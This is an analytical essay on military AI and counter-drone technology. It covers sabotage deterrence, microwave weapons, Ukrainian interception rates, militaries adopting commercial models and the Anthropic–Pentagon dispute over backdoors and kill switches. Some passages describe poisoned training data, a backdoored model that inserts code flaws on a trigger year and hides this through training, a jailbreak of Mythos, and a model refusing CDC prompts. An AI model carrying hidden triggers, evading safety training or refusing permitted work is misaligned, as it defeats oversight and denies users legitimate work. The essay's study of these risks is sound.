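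Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that halts its project loses the programme, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. So it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. The threat works only if halting brings some other benefit, such as a halt by the rival, or if continuing brings further costs. In a simple model, a state continues when:

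(1 − p)V − C > S

Here p is the chance that sabotage succeeds, V is what the state expects to gain from finishing, C is what it loses from the confrontation, and S is the value of a mutual halt. Suppose V is 100, C is 10 and S is 30. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, continuing is worth 10, so the state does better to halt. If the state protects its data centres well enough to cut that chance to 50%, continuing is worth 40, so it carries on.

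### Buried, isolated and dispersed data centres

Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a determined military could move AI development into underground or otherwise protected sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading data centres are too large and produce too much heat to hide underground easily. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity turns nearly all of it into heat, and removing that heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 tonnes of water per second. Burying a data centre helps protect its chips, but the pipes and power lines are hard to conceal, and an attacker who destroys them can stop the computers without reaching them.

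An isolated data centre would have the same weaknesses as any air-gapped system, and builders do not yet have all the protection they would need. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works, finds that important defences against the most capable states remain underfunded. Even a failed intrusion might be useful to an attacker. Delaney points out that China could falsely claim to have planted a backdoor in an American model. If the United States believed the claim, its armed forces might not trust the model for sensitive work.

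For the threat of sabotage to work, a project has to be secure enough to keep its technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Delaney therefore suggests that people who want the threat to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with what military owners want, and weaknesses left open for a rival state might also let others in.

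Hacking and covert sabotage are milder ways to stop an AI project than missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if data centres became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, states would depend on threatening missile strikes, which could lead to nuclear war.

Spreading an AI system across many sites could protect it even from missiles, because no single site would be essential. At present, this slows training. If two sites had to exchange a terabyte of updates over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, each exchange would take over 13 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take about 93 days. Developers can reduce the delay by using faster links, compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that this kind of progress will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the most capable AI.

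A rival would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. They also doubt that threats to attack would be credible, since the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack with nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, raises a similar problem. It says a key assumption is that states can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

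Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can deter each other without precise limits, that building protected sites would cost a rival time and money, and that a state that built them would reveal its aggressive intentions. The last point is doubtful, because a state that feared sabotage would protect its data centres whether or not it had aggressive intentions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States do this. They want a more resilient AI industry so that rivals have less reason to start a conflict over AI.

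Hardened data centres probably won't make sabotage impossible soon, but they could make it too slow or dangerous for a rival to rely on. Dispersal is the most serious long-term problem for the proposal, and the only one of the three measures that could also weaken the owner's control. Staff inside a buried or isolated data centre can still cut its power, but the owner of a dispersed system must be able to locate and shut down every copy.

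## Destroying machines that cannot be hacked

Even if a drone's software is flawless, an attacker can shoot it down with a shotgun, catch it in a net or burn out its circuits. Destroying a machine requires no password or knowledge of the model on board, but the attacker must find the machine, reach it in time and be able to afford the weapon.

### How microwaves damage electronics

A high-power microwave weapon aims a beam of very strong radio waves at a machine. Unlike a jammer's noise, these waves drive damaging currents through the machine's circuits. Some of the energy enters through antennas, and satellite receivers are especially easy to damage because their amplifiers have to pick up very faint signals. The rest enters through gaps in the casing and through wiring, since any wire in a radio beam acts as an antenna. Wires and gaps let in the most energy when they are about half a wavelength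 long.

The strength of the beam's electric field, in volts per metre, is roughly:

E = √(30PG) / R

P is the transmitter's power in watts, R is the distance in metres, and G is how many times stronger the dish makes the beam by concentrating it in one direction. *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) simulates a 25-kilowatt weapon with a 60-centimetre dish, for which G is about 130. Its field is about 495 volts per metre at 20 metres and 247 at 40.

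The simulated weapon uses the same frequency as a kitchen microwave oven, 2.45 gigahertz. Half a wavelength at that frequency is about 6 centimetres, a common length for the wires that carry commands to a drone's motor controllers. Jafari and Anbarjafari calculate that such a wire would pick up about 45 volts in a field of 300 volts per metre, while transistors in the controller typically break down at 20 to 40 volts. This would also work on drones that don't use a radio, such as those that fly on a fibre-optic cable or guide themselves, because they still have motors and wires.

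In 10,000 simulated shots with varying aim, wiring and orientation, the weapon disabled the drone 51% of the time at 20 metres and 13% at 40 metres. Firing in short pulses of 500 kilowatts would make the field about 4.5 times as strong and extend the range. But the result depends heavily on how much interference a drone can withstand, which varies widely. In experiments on five commercial motor controllers in *Analysis of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Effects on PWM Command Interpretation* (2026), interference on the command cable could stop a motor, but the strength required varied more than tenfold between controllers.

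According to *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study*, an attacker can use high-power interference without knowing how the target works, but cannot use it to change the target's data in a chosen way. Keeping a drone's design secret therefore gives it little protection from a microwave beam, though an attacker can use the beam to bring the drone down but not to take it over.

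### Shielding

A closed metal box keeps out most radio waves. If it cuts the field inside to a tenth (20 dB), then according to the formula the attacker has to get ten times closer or use a hundred times the power. A weapon that could disable an unshielded drone at 1 kilometre could disable the shielded one only within 100 metres.

Materials that absorb microwaves also help protect circuits. *Microwave Absorption Properties of Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes/Carbonyl Iron Particles/Polyurethane Foams* reports a laboratory test in which a field of 800 volts per metre disrupted an unprotected circuit at several frequencies but did not disrupt one protected by absorbing material.

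*Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements* (Khalil, Wang and Choi, 2025) models a weapon that fires about a thousand pulses a second. Against a vulnerable drone, each pulse had at least a 40% chance of success, and the weapon was more than 99% likely to succeed within a tenth of a second. Against a drone that could take ten times as much energy, the chance of success was about 0.02% per pulse and 20% over a full second. The 20% may be too high, because the model treats each pulse as an independent chance, whereas a drone that has withstood the first hundred pulses will probably withstand the next hundred.

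Shielding a real drone is harder than putting a circuit in a box. The US Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment* (2026) notes that interference generally enters equipment through the connecting cables rather than through the case. A drone's motors sit on its arms, so the designer has to shield or filter each cable that runs to them, which adds weight and cost. An optical fibre is an exception because it carries light rather than electric current.

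### Military and commercial standards

Equipment makers test whether their products keep working in a strong radio field. *Assessment on Radiated Susceptibility Testing Within the DoD and Industry* (Solis, 2018), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, compared the field levels that commercial and military standards required for these tests. The table lists the levels for 2.45 gigahertz. Its last column gives the distance from the simulated 25-kilowatt weapon at which the field would fall to each level, calculated with the formula.

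| Equipment | Field it must work in | Distance from the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, for homes or industry | 1 volt per metre | 9.9 km |
| Military ground equipment | 50 volts per metre | 200 m |
| Complete military ground system | 155 volts per metre | 64 m |

At lower frequencies the commercial level is 3 or 10 volts per metre, and at some frequencies a complete military system must withstand 267 volts per metre.

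These distances do not show where equipment would fail. A laptop that passes at 1 volt per metre may also work at 50, but its maker doesn't have to test it at that level. The military test levels are much higher, but passing them gives limited assurance that equipment would survive a weapon. Jafari and Anbarjafari expect a drone's satellite receiver to have a 50% chance of damage at 150 volts per metre, and its flight computer to have the same chance at 250. Solis also compared average fields, and a pulsed weapon's peak fields are far stronger than its average.

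Some military systems have more protection than these standards require. According to *Electronic and Information Warfare*, bombs designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse can ruin ordinary electronics within a few hundred metres, but should not affect command systems hardened against a nuclear pulse. Not all equipment in military use meets military levels, however. Solis found that the armed forces had introduced several commercial products that had passed only the industry tests.

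### Tests against groups of drones

In an early use of microwaves in war, American forces in Iraq tried to burn out the electronics of roadside bombs with a device called Blow Torch, which *Electronic and Information Warfare* says "didn't work well". Drones are easier targets in some ways, since they fly in the open and crash if their motors stop even briefly.

The best official evidence comes from Britain. DE&S's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, from the defence ministry's purchasing agency, reports that soldiers at a range in Wales used a radio-wave weapon to bring down two swarms in a single engagement and more than 100 drones across all the trials. Each swarm had eight drones, according to DroneXL's *UK’s RapidDestroyer Microwave Weapon Neutralizes Drone Swarms, Signals Shift in Counter-UAV Tech* (2025). The weapon works at up to 1 kilometre, and DE&S's *British Army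 test radiofrequency weapon on drones for the first time* estimates that the energy for each shot costs less than 10 pence. The agency doesn't say how many drones the weapon failed to stop. A sergeant who took part told DE&S that the weapon would be a great asset "with improvements on range and power".

The largest claim comes from the American manufacturer Epirus (2025), which says its Leonidas weapon disabled all 61 drones flown against it at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025, including 49 with one pulse. Axios, the only news organisation present, also reports that all 49 came down at once (*Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds*, 2025). Officials from the US military and nine allied countries watched, but no American authority appears to have publicly confirmed these numbers.

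Epirus chose the flights and arranged the event to suit spectators, and its announcement doesn't give the distance to the drones. Judging from the company's description, all 61 drones came down in about seven engagements, so the perfect score reflects only a few successful shots.

Epirus (2026) later released a video of Leonidas disabling a drone on a fibre-optic cable at a government test site in December 2025. This is again the maker's claim, and one drone is a weak test, but the result is physically plausible.

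### Guns, lasers and interceptor drones

Ukraine stops most Russian attack drones by other means. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* lists fighter jets, anti-aircraft guns such as the German Gepard, crews with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles, and interceptor drones, which chase the attacker and ram it or explode beside it. Guns and shoulder-fired missiles reach only a few kilometres, so their crews must be near the drone's route.

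In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that interceptor drones had doubled their interception rate in four months against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities (Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026)). Russia has responded with faster Shaheds. According to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some had become too fast for their interceptors.

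A laser heats a drone until part of it burns through. If a 50-kilowatt beam takes five seconds to do this and the laser turns 30% of its electricity into light, each shot uses about 0.23 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few pence. But Jafari and Anbarjafari point out that a laser needs clear air and can attack only one drone at a time. Scientific American reports that the US Army has planned to combine missiles, lasers and microwaves in one programme so that each can compensate for the others' weaknesses.

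### How many drones get through

The newest figures come from Ukraine's General Staff:

- In October 2026, Ukrainian forces destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75%, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). They stopped 89% of the conventional ones and 66% of those with jet engines.
- From 29 October to 4 November, they shot down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones, which Russia uses near the front. This is about 91%, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026).
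- From 22 to 28 November, they stopped about 83% of more than 1,900 long-range drones, including decoys. The rate was 77.4% for jet-powered Shaheds and 91% for the rest, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

Rates for 2025 are harder to find. UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025) reports 2,939 Shaheds destroyed in November 2025 but doesn't give the number Russia launched. The Kyiv Independent mentions an earlier rate of around 95% against conventional Shaheds but gives no date for it.

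Ukraine has a reason to report high rates, and outsiders cannot check most of them. The November figure also includes drones stopped by electronic warfare, not only those shot down. The gap between conventional and jet-powered drones is more believable than the exact percentages, because the General Staff gains nothing by admitting that the faster drones often get through. Bad weather, heavy attacks and a shortage of missiles lower the rates further, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*.

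### What it costs to stop them

Microwave weapons cost pennies per shot but are expensive to buy. Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst* reports that the US Army awarded Epirus a $43.55 million contract that includes two microwave systems. If the systems account for the whole price, each costs about $21.8 million. Libertad Digital puts the price of a basic Molniya drone at about $1,500 and that of a Lancet drone at up to $68,000. At those prices, one microwave system costs as much as about 14,500 Molniyas or 320 Lancets.

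The time the system needs to destroy that many drones depends on how many come within range. Suppose it has a range of 1 kilometre, like the British weapon, and so covers 2 kilometres of front. If the 7,947 drones that Russia sent in a week had been spread evenly along 1,000 kilometres, about 16 would have come within range. At that rate, the system would take about 17 years to destroy drones worth its own price if they were all Molniyas, or 20 weeks if they were all Lancets. These estimates leave out the cost of crew, fuel and repairs, and the chance that Russia destroys the system first.

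Whether a microwave system is worth its price depends on the value of what the drones would have hit, as well as the price of the drones. A system that saved five vehicles worth $5 million each would pay for itself, however cheap the drones were. These systems make more sense at an airfield or a headquarters, where there is a lot to protect in a small area, than along an ordinary stretch of front.

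### Numbers against hardening

Even with a 91% interception rate, 722 Russian Lancet and Molniya drones got through in one week. If Russia had sent twice as many and the rate had stayed the same, 1,444 would have got through. The rate may also fall when more drones arrive at once, because a defence can fire only so many shots in the time available. Suppose a laser has a range of 2 kilometres, takes five seconds to destroy a drone and needs two more to aim at the next. Drones flying at 50 metres per second cross that distance in 40 seconds, so the laser can destroy six. If ten arrive together, four get through, even without shielding.

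Money spent on hardening cheap drones could buy more of them instead. A budget of $1.5 million buys 1,000 Molniyas, of which about 90 get through if the defence stops 91%. If shielding added $300 to each, the same budget would buy 833, and 10.8% of them would have to get through to match those 90. Shielding could easily achieve that against microwave weapons, but it does nothing against guns or interceptor drones. Attackers therefore have little reason to pay for it until microwave weapons become common.

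Shielding, armour and decoys add a smaller share to the price of a warship, fighter aircraft or tank than to that of a Molniya, and owners can't easily replace these machines. They are also much harder to disable than a Molniya, but an enemy can afford to send many drones at each one. A hundred Molniyas cost $150,000, and at the same interception rate about nine would reach the target.

An owner who lost control of a large group of cheap drones would face the same numbers as his enemy.

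## Shared technology and dual use

Many cheap attack drones use parts and software that anyone can buy or download. The Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb used ArduPilot, free autopilot software that hobbyists began writing in the late 2000s. Ukrainian intelligence found that the minicomputer in Russia's V2U drone contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that Nvidia sells to makers of robots and smart cameras. ArduPilot's developers say they will not knowingly help anyone arm a drone, but its licence lets anybody copy and change the code.

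Armed forces have adopted commercial language models too. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in its August 2026 ruling on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The court also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk about six weeks earlier.

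When a soldier and a bank clerk use nearly the same model, the soldier's may still be harder to hack or stop, but any difference comes mostly from the network around the model and the terms on which the army gets it.

### Importing commercial weaknesses

A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that other developers adapt to particular jobs. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that armed forces that adopt these models also take on their weaknesses. They think policymakers have worried too much about chatbots helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where a mistake can kill civilians.

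Foundation models learn from huge collections of web pages, so an enemy may be able to poison a model long before any army adopts it. Once the army connects the model to its own databases and programs, anyone who deceives the model may be able to reach those as well.

The training data also include personal information. *Mind the Gap* cites experiments in which researchers recovered training pictures, including photographs of individual people, from image generators. Developers cannot reliably remove such information from a trained model, so a commercial model could help a hostile state identify and track people. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker conclude that military AI and personal data may both need to stay separate from commercial models.

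An enemy can also rent the public version of a commercial model, look for prompts that make it misbehave, and try them on the military version if he can find a way to get text to it. If each prompt that works on the public model has only a 5% chance of working on the military one, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of 50 such prompts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

### Isolation, fine-tuning and testing

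An army can isolate a public model on a classified network, so that strangers cannot send it prompts. The model's mistakes will then affect only the systems the army has connected to it, though documents written by the enemy will still reach the model.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples, can correct some of a commercial model's behaviour. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

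Further training is less reliable against a backdoor. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it made the models better at hiding it.

Testing has a similar gap. According to evidence that the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. This should find mistakes that turn up in ordinary use, but it would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random string of eight letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities.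 A tester who tried a million of them would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it.

These measures therefore help most against outsiders and everyday errors, but do least about a weakness planted during training. Excluding commercial models would not fully solve that problem. An army can use its own pictures to train a narrow model to recognise ships, but a large language model needs far more text than an army produces, so even a purpose-built one would be trained partly on text from the web. The argument in *Mind the Gap* is most persuasive for targeting, where errors kill and a narrow model may be enough. It is weaker for drafting reports on a network where the model can't change anything.

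Sofia and colleagues are more optimistic about civilian technology. They point out that engineers developed many of the relevant methods for cars, factories and power grids, often under dependability requirements as strict as military ones. In their view, the question is what engineers must add or test before using these methods against an enemy. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but car safety tests mostly deal with accidents, whereas an enemy searches for weak points.

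### Can Anthropic switch Claude off?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in two American courts over what a supplier can still do to a model once the military runs it.

Arguing the government's case in a memo dated 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which could contain hidden backdoors. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut off the Pentagon's use of it before or during an operation.

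Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a sworn declaration that the company could not do this. After Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and the Pentagon has to install it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract's ban on autonomous weapons.

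The government did not rebut this. In his second declaration, a week after his first, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself). They were worried that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems.

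The technical evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer. But the Pentagon controls the networks where Claude runs and had a strong reason to contradict the company if it could.

The worry about updates is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss a hidden trigger. The court replied that many suppliers of military software could slip something unwanted into an update. This is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, but it should not reassure the Pentagon, which has the same problem with other suppliers.

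The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a separate designation under a different law. In April the judges asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The fear concerned how Anthropic builds a model before delivery, so it does not conflict with the finding that Anthropic has no access afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's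 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the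 department.

A supplier's power depends mainly on who runs the computers:

| What the supplier does | Model on the supplier's servers | Copy on the military's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the account | The model stops for that customer at once | The copy keeps running |
| Changes the model | The customer may get the change without agreeing to it | Nothing changes unless the military installs the new version |
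| Trains the model to refuse a task | The model refuses | The model refuses if the military accepted it in that form |
| Ends the relationship | The customer loses the model | The military keeps an ageing model, if its contract allows |

A military copy that runs in a commercial cloud falls between the two columns. The model's maker may have no access to it, but the cloud company operates the machines and could in principle turn them off.

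In June 2026, Anthropic cut off Mythos and Fable, two models that it ran for customers. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the US government had ordered a halt to foreign use of both. Masnick reports on the technology blog Techdirt that Anthropic then shut down access to them late on a Friday. A foreign army whose planning depended on either model would have lost access over a weekend because of another government's decision.

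### A switch that others could use

A remote switch would let a maker cut off a buyer who misused its model, or withdraw a version that turned out to be dangerous. But the buyer would depend on the maker's judgement and security. An enemy could disable the model by bribing an employee, stealing the maker's passwords or persuading the maker's government to intervene. Without a switch, the maker has to rely on a contract that it may not be able to enforce.

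Ukraine has experienced both the risks and the benefits of relying on Starlink, which SpaceX runs. In July 2025 a software failure at SpaceX took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the front lost their connections. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to cut off terminals that Russian forces were using without permission, but it could also use that power to disconnect Ukraine.

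Buyers object even when a vendor's control is only contractual. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call the company for permission each time it needed an exception to the two limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects more broadly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

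Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, suggest a way to use commercial models without giving suppliers this power. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of which tasks go to which model, which version runs, what the model may refuse, what the system records and who approves the final action. A supplier can weaken that control without bad intentions, for example by updating a model so that it refuses requests it used to accept. Officers may also come to plan around what one popular model will and won't do.

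In Wei and Shu's design, the supplier's model only produces analysis. State-owned software checks the output against the state's rules and passes it to a person, who decides whether to act, so the model cannot trigger a strike by itself. The software also converts every model's output into one standard format, so the army can replace one supplier's model with another's. Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

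In this design, the army can remove the supplier's switch and keep its own, because every output passes through software that the army can halt. This is another reason to doubt that a system outsiders cannot stop must also be beyond its owner's control.

The proposal has no experiments behind it, and Wei and Shu withhold the details of their own system as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check how well it works. The Anthropic dispute suggests that replacing a model is hard. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable threat but gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products, and during that period the Pentagon would have failed Wei and Shu's test.

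A second supplier would help, but less than it would if the two suppliers were fully independent. If each had an independent 5% chance of cutting off service in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. But two American companies may use the same cloud and must obey the same government. The second model also gives attackers another target, and the state's own software becomes the most valuable target.

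### Hardening for everyone

Protection developed for armed forces also spreads to civilians and rivals. Anyone can download the seL4 kernel, which kept attackers out of DARPA's helicopter. The Chinese carmaker NIO has built a vehicle operating system on it, so Chinese drivers benefit from methods that the Pentagon helped to develop, and a Chinese drone maker could use them too. An armed group is unlikely to have engineers who can write and verify software for seL4, but it could buy a commercial product that contains the kernel.

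Resistance to jamming spreads more easily because the parts are simpler. Antennas that cancel out jamming help glide bombs reach their targets and airliners navigate near war zones. Any group that flies FPV drones can control them through a spool of optical fibre instead of by radio. As these methods spread, whether a machine is military becomes a weaker guide to how hard it is to jam or hack.

### Weights that nobody can recall

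When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model. The company can delete its own copy and change the licence, but neither affects the copies other people have. Theft has the same result. In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model, which the company had meant for approved researchers, and it spread across the internet within days.

Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibits military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. They had trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small dataset for a language model. Meta had no way to switch the model off. The company called it outdated, and nobody has shown that Chinese forces used it in operations. Days after the report, Meta allowed American national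 security agencies to use Llama.

An army that fears its suppliers may prefer a model with published weights, because no company can close its account or force an update on it. But the enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on them. An army can keep a commercial model's weights from the enemy by running it on a classified network, but it then depends on a company for the next version. To avoid both problems, an army has to train its own model, and few countries can afford to train one as capable as the best.

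### What restrictions can achieve

Governments can try to slow this spread with export controls. These work best on things that stay in a few places, such as a model on its maker's servers, and hardly at all on files that are already public. Chips fall in between. Russia obtained the Nvidia module in its V2U drone despite American sanctions, but a module small enough for a drone is much easier to smuggle than the thousands of large chips that a data centre needs.

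The June 2026 order had a drawback for civilian security. Masnick reports that it came after Amazon told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety rules. Mythos is good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic had first given it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software. Cutting off access kept the model from some attackers, but any foreign hospital or bank that relied on it for repairs would have lost it too.

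Older export controls did damage that lasted for decades. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad, including one with 40-bit keys. In 1997 a graduate student found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. The United States relaxed the rules around 2000, but in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. Anti-jamming antennas now present the same choice between restricting a technology and letting civilians protect themselves with it. In 2025 the State Department removed some of these antennas from its list of controlled munitions, which should make them easier to buy for civilian aircraft makers and probably for smugglers.

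Better security for model weights has smaller drawbacks. A thief with a fast connection could copy a one-terabyte model in minutes. If the developer limits the data leaving the machines that hold the model to 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about three months, which gives the developer much more time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. The limit has to be high enough for the model's answers to reach paying customers, and it does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk. Tight security also keeps out independent researchers who might find a backdoor, unless the developer lets them work on its premises. Theft is irreversible, so better security is probably the most worthwhile of the restrictions for unpublished models.

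Under common publication norms, researchers who find a software flaw give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. That is enough time for a website, but an army that takes months to test a patch may still be exposed when the details come out. Waiting longer would protect the army but keep other users of the same software unaware of the flaw. Giving a powerful AI model to selected defenders first has a similar drawback, because the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software may be the last to get it.

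Norms on sharing technology could treat methods of attack differently from methods of defence. A rival who copies the seL4 kernel can make its own drones harder to hijack, but the kernel doesn't help it hijack anyone else's. Keeping seL4 secret would have left civilian cars and aircraft without it and reduced the number of people checking it for mistakes. The case for openness is weaker for anti-jamming antennas, which can keep a bomb on course as well as an airliner.
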